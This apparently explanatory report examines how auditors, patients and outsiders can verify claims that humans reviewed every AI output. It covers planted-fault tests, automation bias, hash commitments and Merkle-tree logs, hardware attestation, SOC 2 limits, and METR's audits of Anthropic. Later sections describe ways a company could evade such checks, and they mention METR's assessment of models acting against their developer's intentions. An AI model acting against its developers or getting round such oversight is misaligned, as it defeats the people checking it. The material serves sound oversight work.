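The checker should also break the result down by doctor. Suppose five doctors each received ten planted letters, four caught all of theirs, and one caught none. The total is still 40 of 50, but a doctor with a true catch rate of 80% would miss all ten only about once in ten million tries. That doctor is probably approving letters unread, so up to a fifth of the company's letters may have had no real review. The interval of 66% to 90% would not be valid either, because it applies only if every planted fault had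 the same chance of being caught.

*Realistic faults* matter because the catch rate depends on which faults the tester plants. Suppose 25 of the letters had the wrong patient's name and the other 25 left out a warning about a drug. The doctors caught 24 of the wrong names (96%) and 16 of the missing warnings (64%), or 80% overall. If nine out of ten genuine faults are omissions, the doctors will catch only about 67% of genuine faults. A company could inflate its score by planting only wrong names.

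The choice of fault can greatly change the test's result. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI reviewers checked five short programs, each with one planted bug. Recognizing the bugs required knowledge of a particular field, such as how insurers divide a premium over a year. Detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how much the code itself revealed. The company's own past errors are a good source of realistic faults, including errors that patients reported and ones that a blind re-review uncovered.

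The test should also include faults that benefit the company. The EDPS describes field experiments in which 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending worked with fair and biased AI systems. The professionals followed the biased recommendations as readily as the fair ones, and employees tended to put their company's interests first. A lender's reviewers might catch a loan the AI wrongly approved but overlook one it wrongly refused.

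*Ignorance of the test* matters because doctors who know that this week's letters contain planted faults will read more carefully than usual. They can know that the company runs such tests, as long as they can't tell when or on which letters. If knowing this makes them more careful all year, the reviews have really improved. The planted letters must look ordinary, and each needs a plausible patient record behind it, because a doctor who finds an empty record will recognize the test.

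Planting too many faults also reveals the test, and it can improve the doctors' results, because people are worse at finding things they rarely see. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues, people searching cluttered images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Fifty planted faults among 10,000 letters would raise the share of faulty letters only from 2.5% to 3%. Among 500 letters, they would raise it to about 11%, and the doctors would probably catch more faults than they normally do.

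A doctor who leaves a planted fault uncorrected may have noticed it and judged it harmless, so the checker should have other doctors confirm beforehand that each fault needs correcting. Someone also has to stop letters with uncorrected faults before they reach patients. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends regularly injecting anomalies where this won't affect anyone, and recording how accurately and quickly reviewers respond. It also suggests tracking override rates, setting workload limits, and having more than one person independently check high-stakes decisions. The EDPS offers the checklist for self-assessment, so completing it doesn't prove compliance.

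### How well people check AI output

A 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues comes close to the hospital company's situation. The researchers gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply, according to the summary in PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the researchers looked at whether the physicians removed the errors before "sending" the replies.

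According to Epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with any given error, a catch rate of 25% to 35%. The trade magazine Medical Economics reports that all but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error. Yet 75% of the participants considered the drafts safe.

Between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts, or 7 to 9 of every 20, went out unedited. For each error, at least four physicians edited the draft but left the error in. An audit that treated any edit as proof of careful review would have counted those reviews as careful. The simulation might exaggerate the problem because no real patient was at risk, or understate it because 22% of the drafts were faulty, probably far more than doctors see in a good commercial product.

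Other medical results are more encouraging. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* audited 50 AI drafts and found one invention, a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from that draft removed it, while the least experienced left it in. With only six physicians and one invention, the true catch rate could be anywhere from 36% to nearly 100%. *For the record* cites a larger effect from a study of speech-recognition notes, where human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%.

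Part of the difficulty is automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output, which can lead people to follow wrong advice or overlook problems the machine didn't mention. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. A review tool adds such effort when approving an output takes one click but rejecting it requires a written explanation.

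*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured the effect among pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumor cells in a sample first on their own and then after seeing an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, the experts changed their answer about whether the figure was above 25%. In 38 of those cases they gave up a correct answer, and in the other 29 they corrected a wrong one. The 38 cases are about 7% of all assessments, but the AI's advice was good in many of the 560, so the experts must have accepted a larger share of the bad advice. Time pressure did not make such mistakes more common, but it made them worse. A checker who finds that reviewers were rushed should therefore look at the size of the errors they let through as well as the number.

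Students at the US Military Academy and members of the public took part in a similar experiment, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). People dropped their own answer for an AI's wrong one at a rate of 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other. The study could not detect the other kind of automation bias, in which people miss a problem because the AI never raised it.

Researchers disagree about how much these findings apply to professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The four that didn't all tested experts on tasks from their own work. Many of the others paid online workers to do unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend, and those workers had good reason to hurry. The bias was much weaker or absent where experts did realistic tasks.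 This is a good argument against assuming that a hospital's doctors approve every output without checking it. It is less reassuring about contractors paid by the item, whose incentives resemble those of the online workers.

The AI's explanations don't reliably solve the problem. In a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians, described by the EDPS, wrong advice about antidepressants did the most damage when it came with an easily understood explanation. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when they make the answer easy to check, so a link to the relevant line of the patient's record should help more than a paragraph of confident reasoning.

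The evidence on human reviewers is thinner for software. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites one study in which 45% of AI-written code samples failed security tests, and another which reported that developers trust such code too much and skip critical review. These results are a reason to test the reviewers, but they don't show how often reviewers catch flaws.

### When published errors expose the review

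Readers sometimes carry out the test by accident. In late 2022 the technology site CNET began publishing personal finance articles written by software, with a notice that an editor had "thoroughly edited and fact-checked" them. In January 2023 the website Futurism pointed out an error in one article, which gave a year's interest on $10,000 in savings at 3% as $10,300 instead of $300. CNET then rechecked all 77 articles and corrected 41 of them. Some of the corrections were minor, but errors in more than half the articles are hard to reconcile with thorough fact-checking.

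More recently, consultancies have published reports with invented sources. In October 2025, Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for an Australian government report that cited nonexistent references. The next month, *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) described a report Deloitte wrote for a Canadian province about its shortage of doctors and nurses. According to the article, the report cited several fake studies and attributed them to real researchers.

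KPMG published a report on companies' use of AI agents in October 2025 and withdrew it in June 2026. *KPMG pulled its AI report* (Constantin, 2026) says that the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London all disputed the report's claims about them. GPTZero, a company that detects AI-written text, attributed the mistakes to AI. Calling any of the four organizations before publication could have exposed the problem, whether or not AI wrote the text.

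PwC's case followed in the summer. The Irish Times' *PwC published ‘thought leadership’ reports marred by AI hallucinations* (2026) covers documents meant to attract clients in the Middle East. TechRadar's *PwC left red-faced after being caught using AI hallucinations and fake citations* describes fabricated citations and fake footnotes in several reports from 2024 to 2026.

These reviewers may well have read the reports. In *Don't Trust. Verify*, Rochia (2026), a former compliance officer, distinguishes reviewing an output, which means judging whether it looks acceptable, from verifying it, which means examining how it came about. A fake study with a real researcher's name on it looks acceptable, so someone has to search for the study to catch it. This is why Hom (2026), an internal auditor, advises colleagues in *AI Output* to open every source.

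The cases can't show how often review fails, because the public never hears about the fake citations that reviewers removed. They do suggest an inexpensive test that needs no cooperation from the firm. An outsider can look up every source cited in a random sample of the firm's published reports. If a report cites several sources that don't exist, the firm can hardly claim that someone checked the report's citations, although someone may have read every page.

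## Logs and cryptographic proof

Short deadlines make it harder for a company to forge missing approvals once a checker has chosen the sample. A tamper-evident log makes such forgery visible because outsiders can detect later changes or deletions. These logs rely on a few cryptographic tools that are simple enough to work through by hand.

### Sealing a single record

A hash function turns any file into a short string of fixed length, called its hash. SHA-3-512, for example, gives 512 bits, usually written as 128 characters. The same file always has the same hash, but moving one comma changes the hash completely. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash.

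Suppose the hospital-letter company makes a hash commitment by publishing the hash of its June 3 review records that evening while keeping the records private. In July, a checker receives the records, computes their hash, and compares it with the published one. If the two match, nobody has changed the records since June 3.

An outsider could work out a short record, such as "letter 4,812, approved by Dr. Lee at 9:14", by hashing every plausible combination of doctor and time until one matched. The company should therefore add a long random number to each record before hashing it, and reveal the number along with the record.

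### Four letters in a tree

A Merkle tree lets a company commit to a whole list with a single hash. Suppose the list has four letters. The company hashes each letter's record, giving A, B, C and D, then hashes them in pairs until one hash remains:

left = H(A, B)

right = H(C, D)

root = H(left, right)

Here H(A, B) means the hash of A and B joined together. The company publishes only the root. Changing any of the four records would change the root.

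A patient who received letter 3 can now check that the log contains it. The company sends the patient the letter's record and two hashes, D and *left*. The patient hashes the record to get C, combines C with D to get *right*, and combines *left* with *right* to get a root. If it matches the published root, letter 3 is in the log. The hashes D and *left* are the inclusion proof, and they don't reveal what the other letters said.

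Doubling the list adds one hash to the proof. A proof for one of June's 206,400 letters needs at most 18 hashes, and one for any of 2.5 billion daily chatbot answers needs at most 32, which is about a kilobyte with 256-bit hashes.

A consistency proof shows that entries have been added to a log without changing or removing earlier ones. Suppose the log held three letters on Monday and its root was H(left, C). On Tuesday the company added a fourth letter, which changed the root to H(left, H(C, D)). The company gives the checker the hashes left, C and D, and the checker computes both roots. If both match the published ones, Monday's three letters are still in the log, unaltered and in the same order. If the company had rewritten letter 1, left would have changed, and no single value of left would have produced both published roots.

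None of this establishes completeness. A tree of four letters has a perfectly valid root even if the company sent five.

### How web browsers force certificates into a log

Certificate Transparency, which protects the web's identity system, handles completeness in an unusual way. A browser recognizes a bank's website by its certificate, a file signed by an organization called a certification authority. A careless or hacked authority can issue a certificate for the bank's name to a criminal, and the bank might never find out.

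*RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) describes an experimental second version of Certificate Transparency. Public logs store certificates in Merkle trees, and anyone can search them for certificates that domain owners never requested. When an authority submits a certificate, the log returns a signed timestamp, which commits the log's operator to including the certificate. Anyone who has the timestamp can later demand an inclusion proof, and if the log can't supply one, the operator has broken that commitment.

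The pressure to log every certificate comes from browsers. An unlogged certificate is of little use if browsers reject certificates without log timestamps, as Chrome and Safari already do. For hospital letters, the equivalent would be a mail system that sends only letters with a timestamp from the review log. Unlogged letters could then leave only by another route.

A dishonest log can still show different trees to different people, each consistent with itself, so Laurie and colleagues say that users have to treat the log as a trusted third party. According to Sachde, who proposes running logs on protected hardware, browsers also don't check that every timestamped certificate entered the log. Browsers rely on the log operators and require timestamps from two logs as a safeguard. A hospital scheme would similarly need several outside organizations to save the company's daily root and compare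 copies.

### Anthropic's disclosure ledger

The ledger that accompanies Anthropic's vulnerability dashboard is a working example of hash commitments. On November 2, 2026, it contained 7,349 SHA-3-512 hashes. Anthropic says each is the hash of a document that describes one finding, including the project, the location of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it, and the severity ratings. Anthropic publishes the document when the disclosure window closes, and anyone can then hash it and compare the result with the ledger.

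The ledger lets Anthropic commit to the details of a flaw without helping attackers exploit it. In June, the security writer Schneier (2026) objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that the company was withholding details and just saying "trust us". The ledger is a reasonable answer to this objection for any single finding once its details are published, but a much weaker one for the totals.

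Until the details behind a hash are published, it could stand for anything, including a mistake. A company could commit to thousands of guesses and later reveal only the correct ones. Anthropic's rules would make this visible, because the company promises never to remove a hash and marks abandoned entries as withdrawn. Outsiders can test that promise by saving complete copies of the ledger and comparing them, which is easy because all 7,349 hashes fit in half a megabyte.

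The ledger's dates are less reliable than its hashes. According to Anthropic's dashboard, the "date committed" comes from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash was computed or first listed. An entry dated October 31 therefore doesn't prove that the hash existed that day. A copy saved by an outsider is better evidence, since the hash must have existed by the day they saved it.

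The ledger also can't establish that Anthropic committed to every finding. It covers only findings that the company has reported or plans to report, and it has 7,349 entries, including some withdrawn or duplicate ones, out of 37,966 candidates. In May, the company promised on its dashboard to provide a hash for "every finding we've disclosed" that was still inside the disclosure window, but by November the description no longer included the word "every".

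Maintainers would be well placed to test either wording, but the ledger hides project names until the window closes. They also can't find the right entry by hashing the report, because the sealed document includes other details, such as when Anthropic created the record. If Anthropic sent each maintainer the hash with the report, the maintainer could find the entry in seconds.

A matching hash also does not show that a person reviewed the finding. The sealed document has a field for an outside firm's severity rating but none for the reviewer's name or the time of the review. If the document contains a rating, a matching hash shows only that the rating was there when Anthropic computed the hash.

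### What VulnCheck found by comparing lists

Garrity tested the ledger from outside by comparing it with public security advisories. In June, Garrity reported that the ledger lacked CVE-2026-4747, the only flaw with a public catalog number (a CVE) in Anthropic's original announcement of the project. The ledger showed 27 fixed findings, while the dashboard counted 88 advisories. The ledger gave CVE numbers for only 14 of the flaws it had revealed, although all of them had CVE numbers. Ten other findings had passed the 90-day deadline for publication but were still hidden.

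Anthropic added many entries in late summer, but the numbers still didn't match. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found 421 patched flaws on the dashboard and 202 in the ledger. The main ledger contained 82 CVE numbers, while the separate list of CVEs contained 70. Of the 2,736 entries at the time, 245 (9%) were withdrawn. Garrity also noted that Anthropic had updated the ledger only in two large batches, so the "public reveal" date on an entry wasn't the day the public could first read it.

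Some of these gaps may have an innocent explanation. A flaw can be patched while its details are still inside the disclosure window, and Anthropic's lists leave out catalog numbers that the issuing authority hasn't published yet. That explanation doesn't apply to CVE-2026-4747, which was already public. The ledger included it by November, but if Anthropic computed its hash after the flaw became public, the hash isn't evidence of when Claude found the flaw.

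Comparing lists and counts exposed all of these discrepancies. Recomputing the hashes would have missed them all, because that check can only detect mismatches with hashes that were published.

### Letting each person check one entry

Cryptocurrency exchanges have a similar problem with completeness. An exchange that owes its customers more than it holds can appear solvent by leaving some customers off its list of debts. Many exchanges therefore publish a proof of liabilities, which lets customers check that the list includes their balances.

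*Mitigating Collusion in Proofs of Liabilities* (Mohamed and Karame, 2026) describes an early design by Maxwell and Todd that uses a Merkle tree with sums. Suppose an exchange owes four customers 5, 3, 2 and 10 coins. The left half of the tree carries the sum 8, the right half 12, and the root 20. If the exchange leaves out the last customer, the total falls to 10, but that customer can no longer get a valid inclusion proof. Omissions can be caught without anyone inspecting the whole list, as long as enough of the omitted customers check whether they are included.

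If k customers are missing, and each checks with probability p, the chance that at least one of them notices is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Kim, Bator and colleagues (2026), in *LPOR*, apply this formula to an exchange that omits 100 of its 10 million customers. The chance of detection is about 10% if 0.1% of customers check, and 99% if 5% check. They argue that today's proofs are too awkward for ordinary people and propose a public table that customers can read without special software. However, they assumed the participation rates without measuring them, so the benefit of the simpler design is still a guess.

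An AI company could adapt the idea by printing a receipt on every output, such as a code that patients can scan to check whether their letter is in the published log. The table gives the chance that at least one patient finds that their letter is missing.

| Share of patients who check | 1 letter omitted | 10 omitted | 100 omitted | 1,300 omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 12% |
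| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 73% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

The last column uses the 1,300 letters missing from the log in the earlier billing example. By the rule of three, the chance of detection reaches 95% when the number of omitted letters times the share of patients who check is about 3. If even a modest share of patients checked, they would therefore expose a fault that affects thousands of letters, but a single omission would probably go unnoticed.

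The formula assumes that the omitted people are as likely to check as anyone else. Mohamed and Karame criticize earlier work that relied on this assumption to argue that checks by 0.05% of users could be enough. An exchange can predict who is likely to check and omit the others. It can also agree to let a large customer withdraw money before everyone else in return for not checking. If the deal goes wrong, the customer can still complain and pretend to be a victim. Mohamed and Karame propose requiring the customer's digital signature for every change to a balance, so that the exchange can't secretly set it to zero.

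The hospital company could exploit the same weakness by leaving letters to very old patients out of the log, since these patients may be less likely to scan a code. Each receipt also needs a number unique to its letter. Otherwise the company could show the same log entry to two patients who received identical text. Patients also have to know that every letter should carry a receipt, because a letter that bypassed the logging software wouldn't have one.

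It would be better if the app in which patients read their letters checked every receipt automatically, so that patients didn't have to. Close to 100% of letters delivered through the app would then be checked. This still wouldn't test drafts that nobody receives. It also wouldn't show whether a human reviewed a letter, because a valid receipt means only that the letter is in the log.

### Proving which software ran

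Receipts are only as reliable as the software that issues them, and outsiders can't normally see what runs on a company's servers. Hardware attestation gives them a way to check. It uses an enclave, a protected area of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the computer's owner can't read it.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how a user can check which software an enclave is running. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to derive a signing key. As the enclave starts, it hashes each layer of its software before running it. The chip signs a report containing those hashes and a random number that the user chose, so that the company can't reuse an old report. The user checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with the expected ones before sending any data.

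A hash identifies a program only if someone can connect the hash to readable code. The developer should publish the source code and make the build reproducible, so that anyone who compiles the code gets exactly the same file. If the company substitutes a different program, a single honest person can expose the mismatch by rebuilding the published version.

The user still has to trust the chip's manufacturer, whose lowest-level software is usually secret. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, urges users to adopt the technology only when the expected security benefits exceed the development costs, and to account for the remaining risks.

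Apple uses attestation to enforce a universal claim. Its servers handle AI requests that are too demanding for a phone, and Apple promises in *Private Cloud Compute* that user data sent there is never available to Apple, even to staff who run the service. The servers have no remote login for administrators and no general-purpose logging, and they delete the data after answering.

Apple puts the hashes of all the servers' software in an append-only public log. The phone enforces the logging requirement by encrypting its request so that only servers whose attested software matches an entry in the log can read it. Browsers similarly reject unlogged certificates, but the phone blocks unlogged software before any harm is done.

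Software can appear in the log without anyone having inspected it. Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish the software after logging it, so a phone may send data to a version that outside researchers haven't yet seen. Apple also designs the chips, the servers' software and the phones. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) warns that attestation doesn't protect users from a provider that controls the whole attestation system.

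In June 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centers. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, any component there that could leak user data if compromised must be attested through at least two independent vendors, which reduces dependence on any one company. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the service. But it said the full set of protections would arrive gradually over the summer's preview period, so a claim in June that every request had all of them would have been premature.

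### Attested audits and proofs of single answers

A company may claim that every answer comes from a model that passed a safety test. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that could support this claim. An enclave runs the test on the model and publishes the score in a log, along with hashes of the model and the test. Later, another enclave runs the model for users and attaches a signed statement to each reply, linking it to the tested model and its score. On ordinary processors, the prototype cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on a graphics chip without an enclave. The researchers expected suitable graphics chips to reduce the overhead to about fivefold.

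By November 2026, Trask and colleagues had tested a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on an NVIDIA chip with this kind of protection. The evaluators kept their questions secret from Google, and Google kept the model secret from them. The test wasn't fully independent, because the evaluators couldn't inspect all of Google's code and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. The team found that legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle than computing cost.

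Cryptographic proofs can remove the need to trust the chip. The company proves mathematically that a particular model produced an answer, in some designs without revealing the model. Such proofs used to be extremely slow, but *Sable* (2026) reports a proving time of 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per parameter and token for a model with 32 billion parameters, or 15 to 24 seconds for 1,000 tokens. This is 40 to 64 times faster than an older system, partly because of better hardware. Sable doesn't yet hide the model.

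Checking only part of the computation takes fewer resources but leaves room for cheating. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes proofs for individual answers that test random pieces of the computation. At the default settings, a company could skip or replace just under half of the computation for every answer and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth makes the proof take about 6.6 times as many resources.

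Another approach is to rerun a sample of answers on a trusted copy of the model. *DiFR* (2025) could detect a switch to a heavily compressed model almost perfectly from 300 tokens of output. This works well when a company uses the compressed model throughout, but a sample can miss a rare substitution. The checker also needs a copy of the model, which companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI don't give to customers.

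*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) points out that a proof of a replayed computation isn't evidence that the original run took place. A company could answer a customer with one program, then later run a different program that gives the same text and produce a valid proof of that run. If the claim is that every answer passed through a safety filter before release, the checker therefore needs evidence from the time of release. Proofs from the main service also wouldn't cover a forgotten route to the model, such as Anthropic's contractor platforms, unless users on that route refused answers that lacked proofs.

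### From a program to a person

The hospital company could combine these tools. An attested program would release a letter only after receiving a doctor's digital signature on its exact text, and would record the signature in an append-only log. Outsiders could then verify that every letter the program released was approved beforehand, and that nobody had edited the text or backdated the signature. If each doctor signed with a device that required a fingerprint, using a script to approve letters in a doctor's name would be much harder.

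A doctor who touches the device every two seconds without reading would still produce valid signatures. An eye tracker could add evidence of where the doctor looked, but not of whether the doctor noticed a wrong dose. Planted faults and blind re-review remain better tests of attention, and a hash commitment can make their results harder to dispute. Before the test starts, the checker publishes a hash of the list of planted faults. When the checker reveals the list at the end, the company can confirm that nobody has changed it.

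## What an independent auditor can vouch for

Most of the tests described so far require the company's logs and its staff's cooperation. A hospital that buys the letter-drafting tool probably won't get either, so it may have to rely on an auditor who had both. How much it can rely on the auditor depends on what the auditor agreed to check and what the company let the auditor see.

### From a signature to an opinion

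An attestation is a signed statement that a claim is true. The company can sign one itself, for example by having an executive certify that doctors approved every letter. This gives the executive a reason to check, but it adds no outside evidence.

The company can also hire an accountant to perform *agreed procedures*. They agree on specific steps, and the accountant reports the results without drawing a conclusion: "We selected 40 letters from the June log and found a doctor's approval for each." That sentence would be accurate even if 1,300 letters were missing from the log, because nobody asked the accountant to look for them. Agreed procedures are more useful to a customer who helps choose them. The hospital, for example, could ask the accountant to match every letter on its bills with an approval.

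ISAE 3000, the international standard for auditing claims outside the financial accounts, sets out two levels of assurance, limited and reasonable. In both, the auditor chooses the procedures and reaches a conclusion. An auditor giving *limited assurance* does less work, often mainly asking questions and comparing figures, and concludes only that they found nothing to suggest the claim was materially wrong. That conclusion is weak evidence if the auditor did little checking. An auditor giving *reasonable assurance* tests the records until the risk of a wrong conclusion is acceptably low, then states an opinion that the claim is correct "in all material respects".

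An error is material if it could reasonably influence the people who rely on the claim. One unapproved letter among June's 206,400 may look too small to matter, but it makes "every letter" false. An auditor can therefore follow the rules and give a clean opinion on a universal claim that isn't true. To prevent this, the company and the auditor can agree at the start that a single unapproved letter counts as material. The auditor then has to match every letter sent with its approval, which a computer can do quickly if the records of letters and approvals are complete.

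### What a SOC 2 Type 2 report tests

Companies that sell software to other businesses often advertise a SOC 2 Type 2 report. SOC stands for System and Organization Controls, a set of examinations designed by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A control is a procedure meant to prevent or catch errors, such as having software hold each letter until a doctor approves it. In a Type 2 examination, an accounting firm gives reasonable assurance that the company described its system fairly, designed suitable controls, and kept them working throughout a stated period, often six or twelve months. A Type 1 report covers only the description and the design of the controls, as of a single date.

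To test the approval control, the auditor might try to release a letter without approval, then draw 25 letters and check each for the doctor's name and the time. If all 25 have both, up to 11% of the letters could still lack approval, by the sampling formula given earlier.

Often the auditor won't have tested the approvals. SOC 2 has five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Only security is required, and it mainly concerns protection against unauthorized access. Processing integrity, which covers whether a system handles data completely and accurately, is closer to a promise about review, but the company decides whether to include it. A customer who sees a SOC 2 badge on the letter company's website may therefore learn only that an auditor found its security controls to be sound.

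Even a report that covers approvals can leave "every letter" untested:

- *Scope.* The company draws the boundary of the system. If it leaves out the mobile app, the auditor has no reason to look at letters drafted there.
- *Period.* A report on January to June doesn't cover July. Companies often fill the time until the next report with a "bridge letter", in which managers say that nothing important has changed. No auditor has checked that letter.
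- *Carve-outs.* Suppose an outside firm supplies the doctors who work at night. Under the carve-out method, the auditor excludes that firm's controls from the examination. Under the alternative, the inclusive method, the auditor tests them too.
- *Materiality.* If one of the 25 letters has no approval, the auditor lists the exception in the table of test results but can still give a clean opinion on the system as a whole. That table may refute the universal claim in a report whose first pages look favorable.

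Companies usually share SOC 2 reports only with current and prospective customers under a confidentiality agreement. A hospital should ask for the full report and read the system description, the list of carved-out suppliers and the table of results before the auditor's opinion.

### The access that "every" requires

An auditor who wants to say more than "the control usually works" needs the raw logs, since a summary can hide how the company treated missing items. METR, the nonprofit investigating the Claude break-ins, found an example when it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily replace entry-level researchers. One employee hadn't answered a question, and METR found that Anthropic had counted the missing answer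 as a negative one. The mistake probably helped Anthropic's case. Under the PCAOB's rule for untestable items, an auditor would have counted a missing record against the company.

The auditor also needs *the right to draw samples*, choosing which systems to sample as well as which letters. A company that lets the auditor pick any letter from the main product, but none from a version built for one large customer, prevents the auditor from finding exceptions in that version.

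*Interviews* can uncover problems that don't show up in records. The GMAC affidavits looked properly signed until Jeffrey Stephan testified that he hadn't verified the facts. The auditor should talk to the doctors who review the outputs, without their managers present, and ask what happens when the queue gets too long.

Unannounced checks matter because a company with two weeks' notice can put extra doctors on duty. An auditor who arrives on a Saturday night sees the usual staffing.

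Finally, the auditor needs *freedom to publish*, including freedom to disclose that the company refused access to something. An auditor can report on a universal claim while revealing little that companies want kept secret. Publishing how many letters were sent, how many were matched with approvals, and how many had none gives outsiders most of what they need, without quoting a letter or describing the software.

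### Four levels of assurance for AI companies

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of leading AI developers. They designed the levels partly to rule out what they call abstraction errors, in which an auditor is right about the part of a company examined but wrong about the company as a whole. For example, an auditor might find the flagship product well controlled while an internal tool with broader permissions runs unchecked, or the company might relax a filter the week after the audit.

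| Level | Duration | Main access | Deception by the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through an API, and a little internal information about the audited system | Can't detect it; the auditor largely takes the company's word |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Internal safety documents, samples of logs, information on past incidents, interviews across departments | Can detect cherry-picked results, but not sophisticated fraud or long-running concealment |
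| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, systems and relevant staff, with detailed logs and continuous monitoring | Can detect most concealment, unless someone has compromised the monitoring or several parties collude |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs throughout the infrastructure, short-notice inspections, several independently chosen audit teams | Designed to catch it even when a well-resourced company tries hard to cheat |

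The sample conclusions that Brundage and colleagues wrote get broader with each level. At AAL-1, the auditor "found no evidence" of a particular danger in a three-week evaluation, which is the negative wording used in limited assurance. At AAL-2, the auditor confirms that the company followed its release procedure "for this deployment". The word "all" first appears at AAL-3, where the auditor has "continuous visibility into all major training runs and deployments".

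A universal claim about a whole company therefore needs AAL-3. An AAL-2 auditor assumes that the areas examined are representative and can't detect problems outside them, which is where exceptions to a universal claim tend to be. Anthropic's list of places to check left out its contractor platforms, and an AAL-2 auditor working from that list could easily have missed them. An AAL-3 auditor would also have an account of how the company used its computing power, which should have revealed the platforms.

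An auditor can support a narrower claim at a lower assurance level. If the letter company promises only that a doctor approved every letter sent through one product from January to June, an auditor with AAL-2 access could support that promise by matching complete delivery records with approvals, provided the company hasn't falsified the records. AAL-4 makes sense where a single exception could be disastrous and the company has a strong reason to hide it. Brundage and colleagues envision AAL-4 for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China on AI safety.

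The higher levels are still largely a plan. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and expected that AAL-2 would be by mid-year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

### What METR could see and publish

Outside access to Anthropic has grown quickly. Brundage and colleagues count METR's October 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage among the first AAL-1 audits. For that review, METR used existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees.

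The agreement to investigate the four break-ins, announced in September 2026, goes further. According to Anthropic, METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. This breadth was useful even before the investigation began, because Anthropic found the fourth incident while assembling the files. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides consent, although Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR thought it needed.

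On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting "employee-like access" and would publish the results of its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic says it can't veto the team's findings. It can require redactions within categories set in advance, but it also decides what falls into them.

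Five days later, METR published a review that it had agreed to do under older terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from the internal version of the August report. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, had been low in July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

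Those conclusions are compatible. Calling the risk low means judging serious harm unlikely, which doesn't require confidence that there is no misalignment. An auditor of the hospital letters could likewise believe that unapproved letters are rare and mostly harmless, but still refuse to sign a statement that there are none.

On November 5, METR published the first large assessment to come from the new access, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It reports that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR's companion piece,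 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. The access let METR publish a judgment that Anthropic may not have welcomed, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

The terms of publication differed greatly between METR's projects, all of them in 2026.

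| Project | Evidence | Control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, February–March | Internal models and non-public information | Companies couldn't veto the public report, but could redact information about themselves or leave without anyone announcing it |
| Test of Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Mainly benchmark scores, a questionnaire and one interview, plus ten working days of access to the model | Anthropic could edit METR's draft; METR approved the final text |
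| Review of the misalignment section, October | The internal Risk Report | Anthropic could veto or redact, and did neither |
| Assessment of AI research, November | Extensive non-public data | Anthropic could redact; METR could disclose that it had |

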